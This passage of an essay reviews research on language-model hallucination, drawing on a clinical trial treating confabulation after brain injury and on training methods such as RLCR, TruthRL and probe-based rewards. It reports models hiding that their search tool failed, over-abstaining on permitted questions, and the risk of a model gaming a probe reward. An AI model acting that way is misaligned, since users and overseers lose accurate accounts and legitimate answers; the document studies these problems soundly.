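This is sound advice for anyone building a product today. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, another of OpenAI's 2025 charts, reports that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's thinking version contain errors. If errors were independent, a report with 20 claims would have only about a 40% chance of being error-free. A law firm that files such reports unread will eventually file one with an error. It makes sense to show the supporting passage beside each claim and to focus human review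 where a mistake would do the most harm.

The evidence doesn't support a fixed minimum error rate, though. In the same chart, OpenAI's older model o3 also had browsing and got 12.7% of claims wrong. On HalluHard's research questions, Claude with search had little more than half GPT-5.2's error rate. GPT-5 nano without search failed on 95.3% of medical claims in HalluHard, but on under 1% of sentences when summarising a single page in MS-Agent. The two tests use different standards, but the model predicted text in both, and in MS-Agent it had more evidence and a simpler task.

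Design changes can remove errors as well as contain them. Hirsch and colleagues told an orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it raw extracts instead of the researchers' notes. This raised the share of properly supported claims by 5% without making the reports worse. The gain is modest and many errors remain, but the changes were simple and required no new training.

Models can also become very good at not inventing information that a document lacks. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models 204 questions about a figure that didn't appear in a long document. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, made no errors, while GPT-5.5 got 98.1% right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 81.4%. No errors in 204 questions is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5%, and a missing figure is easier to recognise than a subtle misreading. But the result is hard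 to reconcile with the idea that a predictor has to invent an answer whenever information is missing.

A model can also lower its error rate by declining difficult tasks. Vectara, which ranks models on how faithfully they summarise articles, calculates each model's hallucination rate only on the articles it does summarise. Vectara therefore publishes both the hallucination rate and the share of articles each model summarised.

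### Facts that nobody can look up

Outside evidence is plentiful for court rulings, published research, software and anything else that people record in public. But people also ask about many things that the model can't look up. The name of someone's childhood dog may not be in any document, a company's sales figures may be in a file that the model isn't allowed to open, and nobody has recorded the winner of an election in 2032. The model can ask the user for the dog's name or the sales figures, which is also a form of grounding. For the election, it can give a prediction and label it as a forecast.

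Models can't always distinguish questions they can answer from questions they can't. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about little-known artworks and papers, some real and some invented. The models tended to guess about the real ones and abstain on the invented ones. In this respect they behaved like most of the patients asked about Princess Lolita. The researchers suspect that an obscure painting leaves just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none.

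Search should help with the obscure painting, since a gallery's website may list its dimensions. A search for the invented painting returns either nothing or a similar painting by someone else. An empty result is only weak evidence that a painting doesn't exist, because the search may have missed the right page, so the model then has to report that the search found nothing.

Models haven't always admitted that they lacked evidence, even when the search tool itself was broken. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra, although both models lacked the same evidence.

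## Remedies that train the model to monitor itself

Even when there is nothing to look up, a model could avoid fabricating by recognising its guesses and withholding or labelling them. If models fabricate because they lack a good check on their guesses, developers may be able to train one. Therapists have tried something similar with patients who confabulate.

### Treating patients who confabulate

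Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, knew of only two earlier treatments, each tried on a single patient. The first patient confabulated and also swore a lot. His therapists had him press a clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, and rewarded him for pressing it. They hoped that monitoring his swearing would help him monitor his confabulations, and after 51 sessions he confabulated less. In the second treatment, therapists compared the confabulations in a patient's diary with what had really happened. That patient improved after 76 sessions, but was also receiving ordinary cognitive rehabilitation.

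Triviño and her co-authors designed a shorter treatment and tried it on 20 patients at a hospital in Granada. All had confabulated for at least three months after a brain injury without improving. Ten began treatment at once, and ten went on a waiting list for three weeks. The treatment had nine sessions over three weeks, each with four steps:

1. The patient learns 12 items, such as a picture of a guitar, a news story or something the therapist did yesterday. In most sessions, the patient only imagines some of the items.
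2. The patient recalls the items straight away and again after ten minutes.
3. For each item, the patient says whether it was seen, heard or imagined, and whether it came from the therapist or the patient.
4. The therapist points out every error, shows the original items again as proof, and advises the patient that "not answering is better than guessing".

The researchers tested everyone before and after the three weeks, using different items and no feedback. These are the averages per patient:

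| | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |
| Errors about the source | 25.1 | 12.2 | 25.7 | 30.2 |

The effect sizes were 2.85 standard deviations for confabulations and 1.25 for correct answers, where 0.8 counts as large. The treated patients left slightly fewer questions unanswered than before and got almost twice as many right, so they didn't improve by refusing to answer, as Schnider's patient did when he denied that any picture had been repeated.

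They also became better at naming sources, with correct judgements rising from about 51% to 76%. Some of this improvement may simply result from the fall in confabulations, because patients also had to name a source for items they had made up.

The benefits seemed to extend to daily life. Before treatment, all ten patients acted on their false memories. Afterwards, only one still did, and only occasionally, according to relatives and therapists. All ten patients on the waiting list still did so every day. When five of them later had the treatment, their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0. Follow-up was limited. Three patients averaged 14.7 confabulations after three months, one had none after nine months, and one had six after 18 months.

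The trial has serious limits. The researchers assigned patients alternately at first, not at random. Some waiting patients left hospital too early, so the researchers began putting people from the city on the waiting list and treating people from elsewhere first. Half the waiting group still left before treatment. The therapist knew each patient's group, and the relatives who reported on daily life knew whether the patient had been treated. The researchers compared the therapy with no treatment, so part of the benefit could have come from the therapist's attention. They also analysed the first 12 patients before recruiting the rest. They excluded people with dementia or a history of alcohol abuse, so the results may not apply to Alzheimer's disease or Korsakoff's syndrome. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a larger randomised trial might well find a smaller difference.

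Triviño and her co-authors infer that the fault lies early in retrieval and that the later, deliberate check still works. They argue that if the injury had destroyed the check, three weeks couldn't have restored it. In their account, several candidate memories normally compete, and the resulting doubt triggers the check. In a confabulating patient, one candidate wins immediately, so the check never starts. After treatment, the patients were still very poor at learning and recalling a list of words, but they produced less than half as many intrusions in free recall than before and were less certain of the few confabulations that remained.

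This is plausible but indirect. The treatment trained attention, source judgements and caution together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. Patients may also have learned a new habit rather than recovered an old one.

### A penalty for misjudged confidence

For a language model, the simplest counterpart of the therapist's feedback is a penalty for being confident and wrong. Luo and Jho (2026), in *Predictive metacognition*, trained models to predict the next token and, at the same time, whether their whole answer would be right:

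total loss = text loss + α × confidence loss

confidence loss = −[y ln c + (1 − y) ln(1 − c)]

Here c is the model's confidence, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the weight of the second loss, set to 0.1. A model that is 90% confident gets a confidence loss of 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. Luo and Jho present the confidence loss as a prediction error about the model's own performance, inspired by predictive processing and by the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that responds to errors.

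Training on 4,000 examples improved the calibration of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 Mini. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, fell from 0.138 to 0.122 for Llama and from 0.155 to 0.128 for Phi. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.252 to 0.224 for Llama and from 0.274 to 0.231 for Phi. Both models also became slightly more accurate. For Llama, prompting alone achieved about a third of the improvement in calibration.

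The training only slightly improved how well Llama's confidence tracked its correctness, raising the correlation between them from 0.754 to 0.777. A standard method that rescales confidence after training, without changing the model's weights, reduced the original Llama's calibration error much more than the training did, to 0.107, though it made the Brier score worse. The trained Llama was on average 63% confident and 85% accurate. Much of its remaining calibration error therefore seems to be underconfidence, which doesn't cause fabrication.

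A model could also learn the right tone from the training examples without learning anything about its own knowledge. The examples paired a question about the chemical formula of water with a confidence of 0.95, one about the causes of climate change with 0.7, and one about next year's stock market with 0.1. A model could learn from these that forecasts call for low confidence. That wouldn't help it tell which birthdays it knows, because a question about a stranger's birthday has the same wording as one about Einstein's.

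### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning instead. Their method, RLCR, asks the model to reason, answer, and state its confidence q, and then rewards it as follows:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
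|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.27 |

The model does best by stating its true chance of being right. An ordinary reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one would give a model with a 30% chance of being right an average of 0.3, whatever confidence it stated.

The form of the penalty can determine whether an honest answer scores higher than a knowingly wrong one. If we replace the squared term with the logarithmic loss that Luo and Jho used, the honest answer scores an average of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31. A model could then do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which would score 0. With the squared penalty, the knowingly wrong answer also scores 0, but the honest answer averages 0.09. Luo and Jho avoid the problem because their text loss trains the model on answers they supply.

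Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on questions that came with eight paragraphs of text. They had removed the evidence from some of these, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. The calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after RLCR, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% for ordinary training and 62.1% for RLCR). On six other sets of questions, the original model had an error of 0.40. Ordinary training raised it slightly to 0.46, while RLCR lowered it to 0.21.

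RLCR also improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the new questions, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.50 (chance) after ordinary training. But its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average, which makes it a poor guide, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers.

In one variation, better calibration came with lower accuracy. Before training a model on mathematics, the researchers had it imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty. This gave the best calibration on other subjects, but accuracy on them was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the imitation step.

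The method is also limited to learning from confidence levels the model already produces, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A model that always gives 90% or 100% gets no training signal showing that 30% would receive a higher reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using the confidence expressed during the model's reasoning as well as the final figure.

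### Penalising errors more than abstentions

Developers can also directly reward the decision to answer or abstain. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained a copy with a binary reward, which gives −1 to abstentions as well as errors. They also tried R-Tuning, which trains a model on examples that answer "I don't know" to questions it never got right in 256 attempts.

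The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions, with no documents provided. The last column is what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

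This comes close to testing the incentive account, since copies of one model received different penalties. The copy whose training penalized abstentions like errors never abstained and made three times as many errors as the TruthRL copy. Training incentives can therefore greatly affect how often a model states falsehoods.

The results also suggest that the model had a usable signal of what it knew. If the TruthRL copy had abstained at random, about 37% of its remaining answers would have been right, the same share as for the copy trained with the binary reward, but about 60% were. It had learned to choose fairly well which questions to answer, though two in five of its answers were still wrong, and the share of all questions it answered correctly was almost 6 percentage points lower than the binary copy's.

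The R-Tuning model abstained almost as often as the TruthRL model, but often on the wrong questions, so it gave far fewer right answers and more wrong ones. When Wei and colleagues tested the models on school mathematics problems, which none of this training had covered, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3% of them and answered 2.4% correctly. The original model answered 83.0% correctly, and the TruthRL model answered 84.6% correctly.

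Rewarding a model for abstaining can also make it abstain too often. In tests with retrieved documents, a reward of half a point for abstaining raised the abstention rate from 24% to 34%. Errors fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but correct answers also fell, from about 57% to 51%.

### Following a target set by the user

Training with a fixed penalty for errors teaches a model one standard of caution, which may be too strict for a pub quiz and too lax for a drug dose. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to follow a target p, given in the prompt, for the minimum share of answers that should be right. A wrong answer loses p / (1 − p) points, the same penalty that would apply under open rubrics with that threshold.

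An earlier attempt at this had failed, because the model behaved much the same whatever the target was. He and colleagues traced the failure to the training arithmetic. The usual method samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two responses are wrong and two are abstentions:

- With a target of 50%, an error costs 1 point, so the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives −1, −1, 1 and 1.
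- With a target of 90%, an error costs 9 points, so the rewards are −9, −9, 0 and 0. The average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, which again gives −1, −1, 1 and 1.

The division removes the difference between the penalties, so the model can't learn from it. He and colleagues left out the division. They also scaled down the rewards for high targets as training went on, because very large penalties made training unstable.

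Their model with 4 billion weights then abstained more often when the target was higher. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstentions rose from 19% to 49% of questions, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%, still 9 points below the strictest target.

It did much worse on obscure facts, where fabrication is most likely. On SimpleQA Verified, a revision of SimpleQA, a larger model with 30 billion weights got 8.3% of questions right when it had to answer them all. The published scores imply that when it could abstain, only about 9% of its answers were right. Its overall score improved because it answered fewer questions, but it had hardly learned to pick the questions it could answer correctly. It chose somewhat better on AA-Omniscience, where roughly 30% of its answers were right at the stricter targets, compared with 20% when it had to answer everything.

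The training data consisted of mathematics problems and questions with supporting paragraphs, so the model had little practice at judging its memory for obscure facts. The result suggests that how often a model abstains can be a misleading measure of such training, because a model can learn to be cautious about a kind of question without learning which of those questions it can answer.

### Stating the payoffs without training

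A method that takes less compute leaves the weights unchanged and states the payoffs in the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and an abstention earns 0.4. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 70% sure. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

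The researchers tested whether models abstained on the right questions by making them guess after every abstention. This let them count how many errors the abstentions had prevented and how many right answers they had withheld. The table gives the results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about little-known subjects.

| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Errors prevented | Right answers withheld |
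|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
| Invitation to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22% | 88% | 53% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |
| Keeping only the most confident answers | 56% | 32% | 66% | 18% |

A plain invitation to say "I don't know" prevented most errors but also more than half of the right answers. The same invitation made Llama 3 8B answer only 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM was more selective, though for GPT-5 mini it did slightly worse than keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence. Averaged over three models, it did 28.7% better than that method on a measure that combines errors prevented with right answers kept.

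### Rewards and warnings from inside the network

All these rewards require someone to know the right answer, which is expensive for long answers with many claims. A probe on the model's internal state could provide a cheaper signal. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar when they trained a small network to decide whether a model should answer, but they left the model itself unchanged. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes both to warn the model of likely errors and to train it:

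1. The model, Gemma 3 12B, writes a long answer.
2. One probe finds the factual claims, and a second estimates whether each is false.
3. When the second probe signals a likely error, the program asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. Further probes estimate whether the retraction or correction was a good one, and this estimate becomes part of the reward.

The researchers first trained the probes on the judgements of a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. Using the probes was about 90 times cheaper than having Gemini judge each retraction or correction.

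The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer errors in its first draft. Another 13 came from fixing errors after a warning, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later errors less likely. Most of the benefit therefore depends on keeping the probes running after training.

Using a probe as a reward also risks teaching the model to score well on the probe instead of telling the truth. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training, so the model being trained couldn't earn rewards by changing its own internal state. It could still learn to write text that the probes scored wrongly. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) takes a similar precaution in a system that answers from retrieved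 documents. It rewards the system using signals from the network's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, and keeps the program that interprets those signals fixed.

### Training a model to name its sources

Ordinary training leaves no record of where a fact came from, but developers can add one. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave each training document a label and trained a model to produce it:

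1. They created 100,000 documents of facts about invented people and inserted a label in each, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", built from parts of the surnames in it.
2. They trained the model to predict the text and labels together.
3. For some documents, they trained it further to answer questions and cite the label. Asked where Lora Johnston works, for example, it should name her employer and give the label of the document that mentions it.
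4. They tested it on the other documents, whose labels it had seen only in step 2.

The model learned to cite many of these documents correctly without becoming much worse at predicting text. But the researchers had to train it on each document several times, with the sentences in a different order each time. They also had to stop it from connecting neighbouring documents in the same batch of text, because otherwise it linked labels to the wrong facts.

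The invented data made the task much easier than it would be with real text. Each fact appeared in exactly one document, so it had a single correct source, whereas a real fact may appear in thousands of documents. The surnames in the labels also gave the model a clue.

The model predicts a label as it does any other token, so it could attach a genuine label to a fact it had made up. But a program can open the labelled document and check the fact, so the training makes it possible to settle some questions about the model's memory with outside evidence.

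### Which remedies monitor the source

Most of these methods monitor confidence. RLCR, TruthRL and the confidence targets reward a model for whether its answer was right, regardless of where the answer came from. The probes in *Features as Rewards* estimate whether a claim is true. The attention signals in the retrieval system come closer to source monitoring because they concern whether an answer is faithful to the supplied documents. Of the methods for models, only source-aware training teaches a model to name a source.

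Monitoring confidence, if it works, is enough for a question like a stranger's birthday. It is less suitable for an assumption already in the conversation, such as the penicillin allergy that the nurse's assistant assumed. The model may be confident in the allergy only because the notes already mention it.

Neither kind of training clearly solves false associations, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. Cheang and colleagues mostly failed to train a model to withhold such answers.

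### Whether the clinic supplied a new idea

So far, research on confabulation has mostly helped describe the problem, and developers could have invented all of these methods without it. The penalty in RLCR comes from a score that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, and rewards for abstaining resemble exam scoring. Luo and Jho started from neuroscience, but their confidence loss is a standard one for training any program to answer yes or no.

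The therapists in Granada also told patients that silence was better than guessing, but the treatment and the training may work differently. If Triviño and her co-authors are right, the patients had an intact check that they weren't using, and 108 practice items were enough to get them to use it again. The model that He and colleagues trained on 30,000 examples still couldn't reliably identify which obscure facts it had learned. The treated patients also replaced many false answers with true ones because they had just learned the items, whereas more careful checking can't help a model recall a birthday it never learned.

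These methods have no close counterpart to one part of the treatment. After every recalled item, patients had to say whether they had seen, heard or imagined it, and the therapist then showed them the original. Ranjan and colleagues gave models feedback on similar questions about pairs of words, but only within a conversation, and the feedback mostly shifted the models' bias. A developer could instead train the weights by having the model carry out a long task using statements from a user, retrieved pages and its own assumptions, and later asking it where each claim came from. The transcript already contains the right answers, so the developer could reward correct attributions without checking whether the claims were true.
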